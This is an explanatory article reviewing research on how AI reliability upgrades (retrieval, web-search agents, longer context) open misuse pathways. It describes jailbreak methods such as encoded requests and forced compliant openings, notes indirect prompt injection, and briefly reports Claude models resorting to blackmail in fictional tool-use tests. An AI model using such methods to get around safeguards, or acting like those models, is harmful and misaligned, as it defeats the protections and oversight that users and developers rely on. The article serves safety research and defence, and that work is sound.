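# When Reliability Improvements Open New Ways to Misuse AI Systems

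## Why a more reliable system is not always a safer one

A reliability upgrade is a change that a developer makes to an AI system so that its answers or actions become more accurate, complete or dependable. Most of these upgrades concern large language models, which companies train on enormous amounts of text and turn into assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers have connected these assistants to search engines and document collections, lengthened the inputs they accept, let them run code and operate other software, and reduced their mistakes. Several of these upgrades have also opened misuse pathways, which are ways for a person to cause harm by using an AI system or hijacking someone else's. Accuracy tests do not reveal these pathways because their questions represent users who want correct answers.

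### Reliability, safety and resistance to misuse

People use the word "safe" for three different properties. A car that starts every cold morning is reliable because it does what its makers built it to do. A gas hob that cuts off the supply when the flame blows out is safe against accidents. A bank card that is worthless without its PIN resists misuse, meaning that it holds up against someone deliberately trying to do harm. A system can have one of these properties without another, as when a reliable car starts as readily for a thief as for its owner.

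Safety engineers drew part of this distinction long before language models. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines reliability as the probability that a component meets its specified requirements over time under given conditions, and treats safety as a property of the whole system. Its example is the Mars Polar Lander. The lander's legs gave off spurious signals as they unfolded during descent, and the onboard software interpreted the signals as touchdown and shut the engines down too early. The legs and the software both worked correctly, but the designers had overlooked how one would affect the other. Reliability and safety can also conflict. By this definition, an operator who ignores a written procedure to prevent an accident is acting unreliably but safely.

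Dulac and his co-writers were writing about accidents, but the gap between reliability and safety is wider when someone is attacking the system. A flaw triggered by one input in a million will rarely cause harm by chance, but a person who finds that input can use it repeatedly. A developer can therefore learn little about the risk of deliberate misuse from a low error rate in ordinary use.

### How refusals arise, and how people get around them

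Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, further training teaches it to follow instructions, and safety training then teaches it to decline harmful requests. In the usual version of safety training, the model first imitates refusals that people have written, then produces its own replies, which a scoring system rewards or penalises. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) points out that a model trained this way is never given the written policy behind the scores, so it has to infer the rule from examples.

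The effect of safety training can be shallow. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested small open models on 330 harmful instructions. The safety-trained version of Meta's Llama-2-7B began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. The version without safety training gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when the researchers forced its replies to begin with an apology and a refusal. When they instead supplied the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50%. Most of what safety training had changed was how a reply begins. Qi and colleagues could deepen the effect by training on replies that start harmfully and then turn back to a refusal. Newer models that reason before answering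 have not clearly escaped the problem. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that the choice between refusing and complying was already largely settled at the start of the reasoning.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse for safety. The user changes the wording of a request but keeps the harmful intent, and *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes the change in wording alone as shifting the model away from refusal. Researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wanted, and the refusal rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model declines.

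In an indirect prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by hiding instructions in material that the system will read, such as a web page or an email. The system follows them as though the user had typed them. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests gives only limited protection, because the hidden instructions may look like a routine task, such as forwarding a file.

Developers and outside testers look for both weaknesses by red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system before or after its release. They also add safeguards around the model, including input and output filters and monitors that read its reasoning.

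### Three ways an upgrade opens a pathway

An upgrade can add a way for outside text to enter the system. For instance, an assistant that answers from retrieved documents takes in anything someone has planted among them.

A reliability improvement can also put the model in situations that its safety training did not cover. For example, a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) allows inputs quite unlike the short chats that developers have tended to use when training models to refuse harmful requests.

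Making a system more reliable can remove the errors that used to defeat misusers. Someone who asks for malicious code and gets a program that crashes has gained little, and a model that makes fewer coding mistakes removes that protection. Jailbreaks used to have a similar drawback for misusers, because the contorted prompt made the model worse at the task. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that this loss of performance shrinks as models improve. For jailbreaks that rely on role-play or injected instructions, the loss across five benchmarks fell sharply between Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and the more capable Sonnet 4, and stayed in single digits for stronger models.

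New channels and vanishing errors are fairly easy to picture. Gaps in safety training take more explaining, and the standard explanation dates from 2023.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) investigated why jailbreaks still worked on models with extensive safety training. They tested 30 jailbreak methods on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests from the two companies' red-teaming. They then tried the best methods on 317 new requests. They labelled each output by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear.

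They traced the failures to two causes. One, which they call competing objectives, arises because a model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a prompt can set these goals against each other. One simple attack asks the model to open its reply with a phrase of eager agreement. Training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions like this one, so the model writes the phrase. Text that begins this way seldom turns into a refusal, so the model goes on to answer the request. The attack worked on 7 of the 32 requests with GPT-4, compared with 2 when the researchers replaced the phrase with a plain greeting. It never worked on Claude v1.3.

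Wei and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, GPT-4's forerunner, on an objective that combined a reward for good answers, a penalty for drifting from the base model, and a term for predicting ordinary text. Safety was therefore traded off against other goals, and making the model bigger does not remove that tradeoff.

Mismatched generalization is the other cause. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model picks up abilities that safety training hasn't taught it to use with care. One example is reading Base64, a standard scheme for writing data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. When the researchers encoded the harmful requests this way and asked for encoded replies, GPT-3.5 Turbo was protected because it mostly could not understand them, and 91% of its outputs were unclear. GPT-4 could read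 them and gave on-topic answers to 34%, compared with 3% for the same requests in plain English.

Upgrading to the larger model made some attacks less effective but made others possible. A popular role-play jailbreak, for example, succeeded on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% with GPT-4. On each of the three models, at least one method still worked for every one of the 32 requests.

Wei and colleagues concluded from this that safeguards must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a principle they call safety-capability parity. A filter that runs on a weaker model cannot flag an encoded request it cannot decode. They also expected the problem to grow as models scaled up. GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, but a successor might.

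### What later work confirmed and revised

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) still sorts jailbreak attacks by these two causes. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that techniques a model resists individually can succeed in combination, and it reports evidence from combined attacks for mismatched generalization. The 2026 work on jailbroken frontier models reports a result much like the Base64 one, in which Claude Opus 4.5 decoded several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

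A similar gap in the coverage of safety training appeared in a setting that Wei and colleagues did not study. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of Anthropic's harmlessness training for its Claude 4 models used chat without tools. This training was not enough when the models acted through tools in fictional ethical dilemmas, where they sometimes resorted to blackmail. Adding tool descriptions to the training conversations improved their behaviour, even though the tools were of no use in those conversations. This evidence concerns models misbehaving on their own, so it bears on misuse only by analogy.

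Half of the ROT13 forecast came true. By December 2024 OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, could decode a ROT13 request. But in the example that OpenAI published, it recognised the encoding as a trick, consulted the company's policy and refused. One transcript chosen by the developer is weak evidence, but o1 also beat GPT-4o and other leading models on a jailbreak benchmark while refusing fewer harmless requests. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) also found that models generally resisted prompt injection better when they used more tokens for reasoning. An ability that makes a new kind of misuse possible can evidently also help prevent it, provided that developers train the model to apply its rules to whatever it decodes.

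The evidence on the effect of model size is mixed. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found almost no correlation between size and average attack success among small models. Larger models did worse against two attacks written in meaningful language, probably because they understood the prompts better. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) instead found that vulnerability fell steeply with size within the Llama and Qwen families of open models. Even there, wrapping a request in a jailbreak template raised every model's log-odds of complying by 1.7 to 2.9, which multiplies the odds by roughly 5 to 18. A model that complied with 2% of plain requests would therefore comply with about 10% to 27% of wrapped ones.

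These findings can be reconciled. Size may well help when a developer applies much the same recipe to larger models, but be far outweighed by differences in effort between developers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, supports that reading. General ability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness between models (R² = 0.097), and the institute attributed the differences mostly to how much work companies had put into defences. Its testers found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, in every system they examined. For two leading systems released six months apart, finding one took an expert 10 minutes on one system and more than seven hours on the other.

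By July 2026 the spread between models was wider still. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes the same automated attacks on four leading models. An attacker could break Grok 4.5 in every domain tested for an estimated $58. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, and FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for either would cost more than $14,000. Its testers held some attacks back, so that figure is a lower bound for comparison and doesn't show that either model is safe. The results suggest that Wei and colleagues were right that scale alone would not fix the problem, and that layered safeguards can make jailbreaks much more expensive than anyone had made them in 2023.

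Some of those safeguards come closer to matching the abilities of the model they protect. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a detector that reads that model's internal activity. In principle, it can use what the model has decoded, even when a separate, weaker filter could not decode the same text. The detector resisted attacks nearly as well as separate filtering models, and combining the two worked better because they made different mistakes.

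### Risk offset

An upgrade's risk offset is the new misuse risk it creates, measured against the risk it removes. The offset is partial if the upgrade makes possible less harm than it prevents, full if the two are equal, and more than full if it makes possible more, in which case people were better off before the upgrade. Suppose a company's assistant starts answering from retrieved documents and gives 100 fewer harmful wrong answers a year, but documents planted by attackers cause 20 equally harmful ones. The offset is then a fifth. A single hijacking of the assistant that did more harm than the 100 prevented errors combined would make the offset more than full.

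Real cases are harder to score because M depends on how many people attempt an attack, how often they succeed and how much harm each success does. An attack success rate measures only how often attempts succeed, so GPT-4's 34% rate on encoded requests does not mean an offset of 34%.

Whether a more reliable system is safer also depends on which users one counts. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. That is a large safety gain if most people who want such content ask plainly and give up when refused. But GPT-4 was no safer than GPT-3.5 against an attacker willing to try every method that Wei and colleagues assembled.

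## Answering from retrieved documents

Retrieval, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), means fetching documents and placing them in a model's input so that it can answer from them. It lets a company build an assistant that answers from the company's manuals or contracts without retraining the model.

### How retrieval works

Developers usually cut a collection of documents into short passages. When a user types a question, a search program called a retriever picks the few passages that match it best. Some retrievers score passages by the words they share with the question. Others turn the question and the passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and pick the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The system then joins an instruction, the chosen passages and the question into one input, and the model writes its answer from that.

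Without documents, a model can answer only from what it learned in training. That knowledge has gaps and goes out of date, and models often fill the gaps with fluent but made-up answers. When a retrieved passage contains the answer, the model can copy it and the user can check it. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) tested five open models on 1,000 harmless questions. The models answered between 3.6% and 9.6% correctly from memory, and between 82.4% and 91.9% when they received a document containing the answer. With distracting documents mixed in, accuracy was only 20.4% to 33.3%, so the gain depends heavily on what the retriever returns. *Look It Up* (2025) reports a similar weakness in built-in web search, which corrected more answers than it spoiled but often failed to find what the model needed.

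### Harmful questions with Wikipedia passages attached

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) found that answering from retrieved documents did not make most of the models tested safer. A company that keeps dangerous material out of its collection might expect retrieval to improve safety as well as accuracy. Planting harmful documents in the collection is a separate kind of attack, which the study assumed had not happened.

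They put 5,592 harmful questions from nine existing test sets to eleven models, ranging from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The questions were plain requests with no jailbreak. Each model answered every question without documents, then with five Wikipedia passages and an instruction to use only those, then with the same passages and permission to use its own knowledge too. In the researchers' notation, the model G produces a response

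r = G(i ⊕ Dₖ ⊕ q),

where i is the instruction, Dₖ the k best-matching passages, q the query, and ⊕ the joining of these pieces into one input. The ordinary chat setting has no Dₖ and a slightly different instruction. Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to sort text into safe and unsafe, judged the answers.

Eight of the eleven models behaved markedly less safely when given retrieved documents. The share of unsafe answers from Meta's Llama-3-8B rose from 0.3% (about 17 questions) to 9.2% (about 514), and those answers went from covering seven of the study's 16 categories of harm to covering all 16. Allowing the model to use its own knowledge made almost no difference.

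The obvious suspect is Wikipedia itself, which describes famous malware, for example, in some detail. An and colleagues therefore checked the passages, using two models as judges and correcting their false alarms by hand. Only 5.3% of the five-passage sets contained a harmful answer to the question. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 31.5% of the time with those sets, but still 7.9% of the time with the safe ones. Weighting the two rates by how often each kind of set came up gives the overall figure:

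0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 9.2%.

About 82% of the model's unsafe answers therefore followed safe passages. Removing every harmful passage would lower the rate of unsafe answers only to about 7.9%.

Share of answers judged unsafe, for eight of the eleven models:

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Documents with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
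| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Zephyr, Claude and Gemma barely changed overall, for different reasons. Zephyr's developers had removed its safety training, so there was little safety behavior left to weaken. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall rate with passages comes to about 1%, roughly three times its rate without them but still the lowest of the eleven models.

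Gemma-7B, a small Google model, looked safe partly because it was bad at reading documents and so declined harmful questions. An and colleagues gave Gemma and ten other models 445 harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved passages. Gemma answered 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%, often on the mistaken ground that the passages held nothing relevant. The other models answered between 63.6% and 77.8% correctly and refused less than 5%. A version of Gemma that read documents better might well have given more harmful answers.

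### Where the unsafe content came from

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that models gave after receiving safe passages, and describe two patterns. In one, the model repurposes information from the passages. For example, when asked for a misleading political speech, a model wrote one denying climate change, using material from a passage about why people deny it and how to counter them.

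In the other pattern, the model adds its own knowledge. For example, Llama-3-8B refused to write a guide to escaping the police in a car chase when it had no documents, but it wrote one when given five harmless passages, including a history of car chases and an account of wartime fighter tactics. Only one of its suggestions came from the passages, and that one garbled a description of how police track cars. The model supplied the rest itself, despite the instruction to use only the documents.

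Some models routinely ignore that instruction. When the researchers attached random passages to harmless questions, a model that relied entirely on the passages should have answered every question wrong, but Phi-3-Medium answered 28.8% correctly. Llama-3-8B answered only 0.3% correctly, so it normally relied on its documents. Its lapse on the car-chase question is therefore harder to attribute to a general habit of answering from memory.

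An and colleagues suspect that safety training teaches a model to refuse direct requests but seldom covers summarising sources. When a request looks like a summarising task, they think, the model complies and, to be helpful, draws on whatever it knows. This is mismatched generalization in Wei and colleagues' sense, with a document task in place of an encoding. An and colleagues did not test this hypothesis inside the models, but later work on agents fits it. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) reports lower refusal rates in models with retrieval, and Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, found that harmful details in an answer were often absent from the page the model had fetched.

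### Jailbreaks that stopped working

Retrieval made some attacks less effective. An and colleagues tested two automated jailbreak methods, GCG and AutoDAN, which add text to the end of a harmful question and use the model's internal calculations to adjust that text until the model is likely to comply. For each model, they chose 50 questions that it refused both with and without documents, and ran each method five times per question. On Llama-3-8B, most of the jailbreaks tuned without documents failed once documents were added.

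They then tuned the jailbreaks with five passages in place. These jailbreaks worked better, but still succeeded less often in testing than in tuning. The text added to the question became part of the query, so the retriever fetched different passages from the ones used in tuning. Jailbreaks for Mistral-7B v0.3, a less safe model, carried over to testing more easily, though a gap between tuning and testing remained.

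A developer who tested only the chat version of Llama-3-8B would therefore have overestimated the danger from these tuned attacks and missed the much simpler problem that plain harmful questions had started to work. The result covers only two attacks, both of which need access to a model's internals, on two small models. Role-play jailbreaks might carry over better because they do not depend on an exact string of tokens.

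### Separating the effects of different documents

An and colleagues gave the models whatever Wikipedia passages the retriever chose for each question. In September 2026, Indira Saravanan and Fraser published an experiment that controlled the documents. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read Wikipedia articles on dangerous subjects and write harmful questions that the articles could help answer. They then put 346 of these questions, spread across 20 kinds of harm, to five open models under four conditions: no documents, a document with the answer, documents on the same topic but without the answer, or random documents on harmless subjects. A separate model checked that the same-topic documents lacked the answer.

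The table shows the share of harmful questions that each model answered correctly. A reply counted as correct if it contained at least some of the specific information in the reference answer. The last column shows accuracy on harmless questions when a document contained the answer.

| Model | No documents | Document with answer | Related documents | Random documents | Harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
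| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% | 90.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% | 87.8% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% | 84.4% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% | 91.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% | 82.4% |

A document containing the answer produced a large rise in every model. Three automated judges also rated the replies for harm, and by majority vote the replies in this condition were the most harmful for all five models. The rise tended to be steepest for technical subjects, such as explosives and chemical weapons.

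An earlier experiment with a single purpose-built collection supported the same conclusion. BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy (2025), in *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval*, mixed harmful passages written by a language model into Wikipedia. When they gave Llama-3-8B the ten best matches for each harmful request, a safety classifier flagged 67% of its answers. They also found that retrievers that did better on harmless questions were better at finding harmful material. DPR, an older retriever, ranked the right passage first for 16% of harmful requests and 45% of the harmless questions in one test set. The newer NV-Embed did so for 59% and 60%. If a collection contains a harmful answer, a better search component is therefore more likely to pass it to the model.

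The judges rated Gemma, Llama and Ministral about as harmful with related documents as with none, or less harmful, and Phi slightly more harmful. Only Qwen became clearly more harmful. When asked how to disperse a chemical agent, Qwen refused if it had no documents. Given related documents, it noted that they lacked the answer, then supplied advice from its own knowledge. Given random documents, it noted only that they lacked the answer.

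All five models looked safest with random documents, but much of that safety resembles Gemma-7B's. Phi-4 declined one question without documents because the subject was harmful, but with random documents it declined the same question because the material was about gardening. The second refusal gives no reason to expect the model to refuse when it retrieves a document that answers the question. The low rates are evidence against the idea that any added text weakens a model's refusals, but some of the random documents were very short, so they are an imperfect test of length.

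### What this changes in the earlier finding

The experiment confirms An and colleagues' result for documents that contain a harmful answer, but gives less support to their result for documents that do not. They had found that safe passages made most models less safe, whereas Indira Saravanan and Fraser found a clear effect of that kind in only one of five models. Llama-3-8B went from 0.3% to 7.9% with safe passages in the earlier study, while its close successor, Llama-3.1-8B, became no more harmful with related documents in the later one.

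Meta may have improved the safety training between the two versions. The questions also differed. An and colleagues counted unlicensed legal advice, tailored financial advice and political campaigning among their 16 harms, and some of their questions asked the model to write something harmful, such as a speech. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out specialised advice and requests to produce harmful content, and asked mostly for specific facts and methods. A harmless passage about climate denial gives a model enough material to write a misleading speech, but a passage that only mentions explosives does not give it a formula it lacks. So the release of a model's own knowledge is a real effect that varies with the model and probably with the kind of request.

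The two studies also don't measure how often each effect would occur in use. Indira Saravanan and Fraser wrote their questions from Wikipedia articles, so an answer was always available to attach. In the earlier study, a harmful answer appeared in only one in 19 sets of passages. A real system's overall rate depends on how often its retriever finds such an answer, which will differ between a chemistry archive and a collection of phone manuals.

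An and colleagues also concluded that the safest model without documents will probably be the safest with them. That was true here of Phi-4, which was the safest in both settings. But Qwen was the third safest of the five without documents and the least safe when given either related documents or a document containing the answer, so a developer could not have identified it as the least safe from chat tests alone.

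### Do better readers give away more?

Across the five models Indira Saravanan and Fraser studied, those that were more accurate at answering harmless questions from documents tended to be less accurate on harmful ones (r = −0.70). The researchers had expected the opposite, and they suggest that the more capable models may also have had better safeguards.

Five models are too few to establish this. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.98 to +0.48, so the true correlation could be zero or even moderately positive. Leaving out just Phi-4 weakens the correlation to −0.50. The models also came from five different developers, so differences in safety training could have produced the pattern even if reading skill had no effect.

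All five models were also competent readers, scoring between 82% and 92% on harmless questions. None read as poorly as Gemma-7B, so the sample could not show whether very weak reading protects a model. Phi-4 was the best reader of the five but gave the fewest correct harmful answers when a document contained them, so a model that reads well does not necessarily pass on everything it reads. To learn whether better reading makes a model safer or less safe, researchers would have to vary one model's reading skill while keeping its safety training fixed.

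### Old models and inconsistent judges

The evidence comes from models that are small, old or both. The strongest models An and colleagues tested date from 2024. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters, and avoided commercial models because asking them the test questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. There seems to be no published test of this kind on the leading models of 2026.

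Size alone did not protect the older models, since GPT-4o's rate roughly tripled with safe passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results suggest that thorough safety training can keep the effect small. Nawal and colleagues studied pages that a user asks the model to fetch, and also found very small shifts in GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model, but larger ones in two Gemini models. Llama-3-8B's 9.2% is therefore not a reliable estimate for current assistants, but it would be wrong to assume that the problem has gone away in all of them.

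The measurements are also rough. Indira Saravanan and Fraser compared their three judges using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The three pairs scored 0.47, 0.48 and 0.66. On questions about cyberattacks, Llama Guard 3 flagged 24.0% of replies and ShieldGemma flagged 4.2%. The judges mostly agreed on which conditions were worse, so the direction of the results is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

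An and colleagues relied on one judge, which agreed with another on 85% of answers. Using the same judge in every condition removes constant errors from the comparison, but some errors may vary between conditions. A summary of a sensitive article is harder to classify than a flat refusal, and retrieval produces more summaries. Part of the rise they measured could therefore be harmless text that the judge flagged.

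Retrieved documents can cause errors in safety filters as well as in models. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of five filters on more than 6,000 harmful queries with harmless Wikipedia passages attached. The passages reversed the filter's verdict on the query in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of those reversals turned a right verdict into a wrong one. When the filters judged the model's replies, 8.4% of verdicts changed. Telling the filters to ignore the passages reduced the reversals in most cases but did not eliminate them. These results do not undermine An and colleagues' figures, because their judge saw only the question and the answer. But a company could weaken its own filter by giving it the whole input, including the retrieved documents.

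An and colleagues recommend safety training specific to retrieval tasks. That training would have to avoid teaching a model to refuse whenever a document looks dangerous. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that Llama-3-8B already refused many harmless questions when the retrieved passages contained harmful text, and refused more when there were more such passages.

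### Harm that is already on Wikipedia

Anyone can look up much of the information that these tests count as harmful. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue for judging models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of existing technology. They were writing about models with downloadable weights, but *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) applies the idea to search and recommends comparing model-based search with ordinary web search. By that standard, a model that repeats an encyclopedia article adds very little risk.

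Indira Saravanan and Fraser make much the same argument for releasing their benchmark. Its contents come from Wikipedia, they write, so publishing it adds no new knowledge and does not make the information meaningfully easier to get. If so, the biggest effect in their data, the jump when a document contains the answer, is clearer evidence that models break their developers' rules than that people gain a dangerous ability.

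The objection is weaker against An and colleagues' results for safe passages, where the model supplied harmful content that the passages lacked. Someone who read all five passages would have learned less than the user did. But a search engine gives access to far more than five passages, and advice as generic as the car-chase guide is probably easy to find.

Both studies compare a model with documents to the same model without them. To measure marginal risk, researchers would need to give some people a retrieval assistant and others a search engine, and see whether the first group got further with a harmful task. Neither team did this, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still make no systematic comparison with existing tools. Developers sometimes set rules before they have such evidence. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI says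 its model should never give detailed instructions for building a bomb.

When an assistant answers from a public encyclopedia, the added risk probably offsets little of the benefit. Everyone who asks an ordinary question gets more accurate answers, while a person with bad intentions mostly saves some reading time. Questions about suicide and self-harm are an exception, and Ministral and Qwen gave more harmful replies to them when a document contained the answer. The danger in these cases depends less on access to facts than on how the assistant responds to someone in crisis, so it is no smaller when the facts are already on Wikipedia.

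Private collections are another exception. A company's assistant may search laboratory procedures or security reports that public search engines can't reach, so the comparison with Wikipedia isn't reassuring for those documents. None of these experiments used such documents.

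## Web search and research agents

In the Wikipedia experiments, retrieval happened once, before the model began its answer. An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps using tools. An agent with a search tool decides whether to search, writes its own queries, reads the results and searches again if they are inadequate. Research agents, such as OpenAI's deep research and Google's Gemini Deep Research, then write a long report on their findings, with sources.

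### How a search agent works

Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, describe the model's input at step t as

Cₜ = (I, x, r₁, q₁, D₁, …, rₜ₋₁, qₜ₋₁, Dₜ₋₁),

where I is the developer's instruction, x the user's request, and each r, q and D the reasoning, query and retrieved passages from an earlier step. From this input the model writes either another query or its final answer. Everything it has read stays in the input, so after a few rounds the user's request may be a small part of a long text that consists mostly of sources and notes.

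An agent can also choose not to search, which makes it safer than a system that always retrieves. Zhan and colleagues gave the small open model Qwen-2.5-7B the 313 harmful instructions in StrongREJECT, a standard test set. On its own, the model gave harmful answers to 14.3% of them. The rate rose to 51.0% when passages were retrieved for every instruction, and to 27.3% when the model decided for itself whether to search. Search affected other models differently. A Mistral model's rate rose from 1.9% alone to 11.2% as an agent, while the larger Qwen-2.5-14B's changed little, from 8.8% to 7.9%. All these agents searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which contains less dangerous material than the open web.

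### Refusals with and without search

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu and colleagues tested agents built from four small open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Some agents searched the live web, and others searched only Wikipedia. They compared the agents with the same models in plain chat. For the open models, they also included "uncensored" versions, which a third party had altered to remove the internal pattern behind refusals. Searching improved accuracy. On questions that Wikipedia could answer, an automated judge's average score for Llama-3.2-3B rose from 2.15 to 2.95 out of 5.

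Two of the four safety test sets contained harmful requests, and the other two concerned social bias. Every model refused less often on all four when it could search. The table shows the share of harmful tasks refused on SafeArena, a set of 250 tasks written to test misuse of web agents. The 95% confidence intervals extend 4 to 12 percentage points on either side.

| Model | Chat | Web agent | Web agent with safety prompt | Uncensored chat |
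|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% | 67% | 65% | 10% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82% | 62% | 79% | 58% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 88% | 61% | 79% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 86% | 57% | 55% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 57% | 73% | – |

Yu and colleagues conclude that agents built on safety-trained models often behave less safely than uncensored models without search, but their figures for harmful requests mostly support a weaker claim. The Llama and Mistral web agents were nearly as unsafe as the uncensored versions, while the Qwen and Gemma agents remained much safer. One exception was a Llama agent with a retriever that matched passages by meaning. It refused 36% of the SafeArena tasks, compared with 54% for the uncensored model.

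Agents refused clearly less often than uncensored models mainly on the bias questions. Gemma refused 96% of one set in chat and 53% as a web agent, while its uncensored version refused 75%. But these questions included whether men or women are more likely to be secretaries, which employment statistics can answer. Although the judge rated the agents' answers as more stereotyped, fewer refusals on such questions are weaker evidence of danger than fewer refusals of requests for help with a crime.

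The safety prompt instructed the agent to consider ethical and legal concerns before writing a query and to check its answer before giving it. On SafeArena, the prompt restored most of the lost refusals in Llama, Gemma and GPT-4o-mini, but none in Qwen or Mistral. A developer could reasonably include such an instruction, but would have to test it on the model they use before relying on it.

Most of the drop in safety appeared when a Llama agent fetched a single Wikipedia document, and fetching up to ten documents at each of four steps added little. Better search did not explain the drop, since safety scores often rose slightly when the researchers improved the queries so that the agent found 49.7% of the relevant documents instead of 16.8%. Like An and colleagues, they suspect that the model treats the request as a summarising job, and they think the instruction to retrieve and answer may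 conflict with the model's training to refuse. The tool descriptions may also matter, which is the subject of *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026).

Access to Wikipedia search reduced refusals less in larger models. The smallest Gemma model, with 1 billion parameters, refused 82% of SafeArena tasks in chat and 24% with search, a gap of 58 percentage points. The 27-billion-parameter version refused 91% and 70%, a gap of 21 points. Yu and colleagues stress that the gap persists at every size.

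They also tested Operator, a commercial OpenAI agent that controlled a web browser. It refused 79% of the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest, compared with 97% for a chat baseline. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* had listed performing harmful tasks at a user's request among the product's added risks.

### What the page adds, and what fetching it adds

When an agent runs freely, its queries, the pages it finds and the timing of its searches all vary together, so it is hard to tell which weakens refusals. Nawal and colleagues separated these factors with AgentREVEAL, a method in which they chose the page in advance. Their dataset, HarmURLBench, pairs 320 harmful behaviours with 1,405 real web pages. GPT-4 rated each page for its relevance to the behaviour and its stance, from opposing it to directly enabling it.

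Eight open models then received the harmful requests under four conditions, and GPT-4o scored their answers from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

| Condition | Mean harm score |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| Page text pasted into the request | 2.47 |
| Page fetched with a tool in response to the harmful request | 2.66 |
| Page fetched in an earlier, harmless turn | 2.44 |

The share of answers scoring 3 or more rose from 28.7% with no web page to 47.1% when the model fetched one for the harmful request. Pasting in the page's text accounted for 0.67 points of the 0.86-point increase in score, and fetching it with a tool added the other 0.19.

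Fetching the page in a separate turn removed about as much harm as the tool had added. Nawal and colleagues attribute this to "commitment bias", in which a model that has already acted on a harmful request by fetching a page becomes less likely to refuse it. Adding a harmless turn before the request achieved only about a third of the reduction, so a longer conversation alone does not explain the effect. However, among six closed models tested later, DeepSeek-V3 was more harmful when the turns were separate. The method is also better suited to an assistant that works from a document the user has already chosen than to one that must search, because a search query normally depends on the request.

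### Pages that warn against harm

Nawal and colleagues found that pages warning against a behaviour made models less cautious on average. The mean harm score was 1.80 with no page, 2.25 (25% higher) with pages that opposed the behaviour, and 2.91 with pages that directly enabled it. In one case, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat, but wrote one after reading a page for fire wardens about evacuation and reporting incidents.

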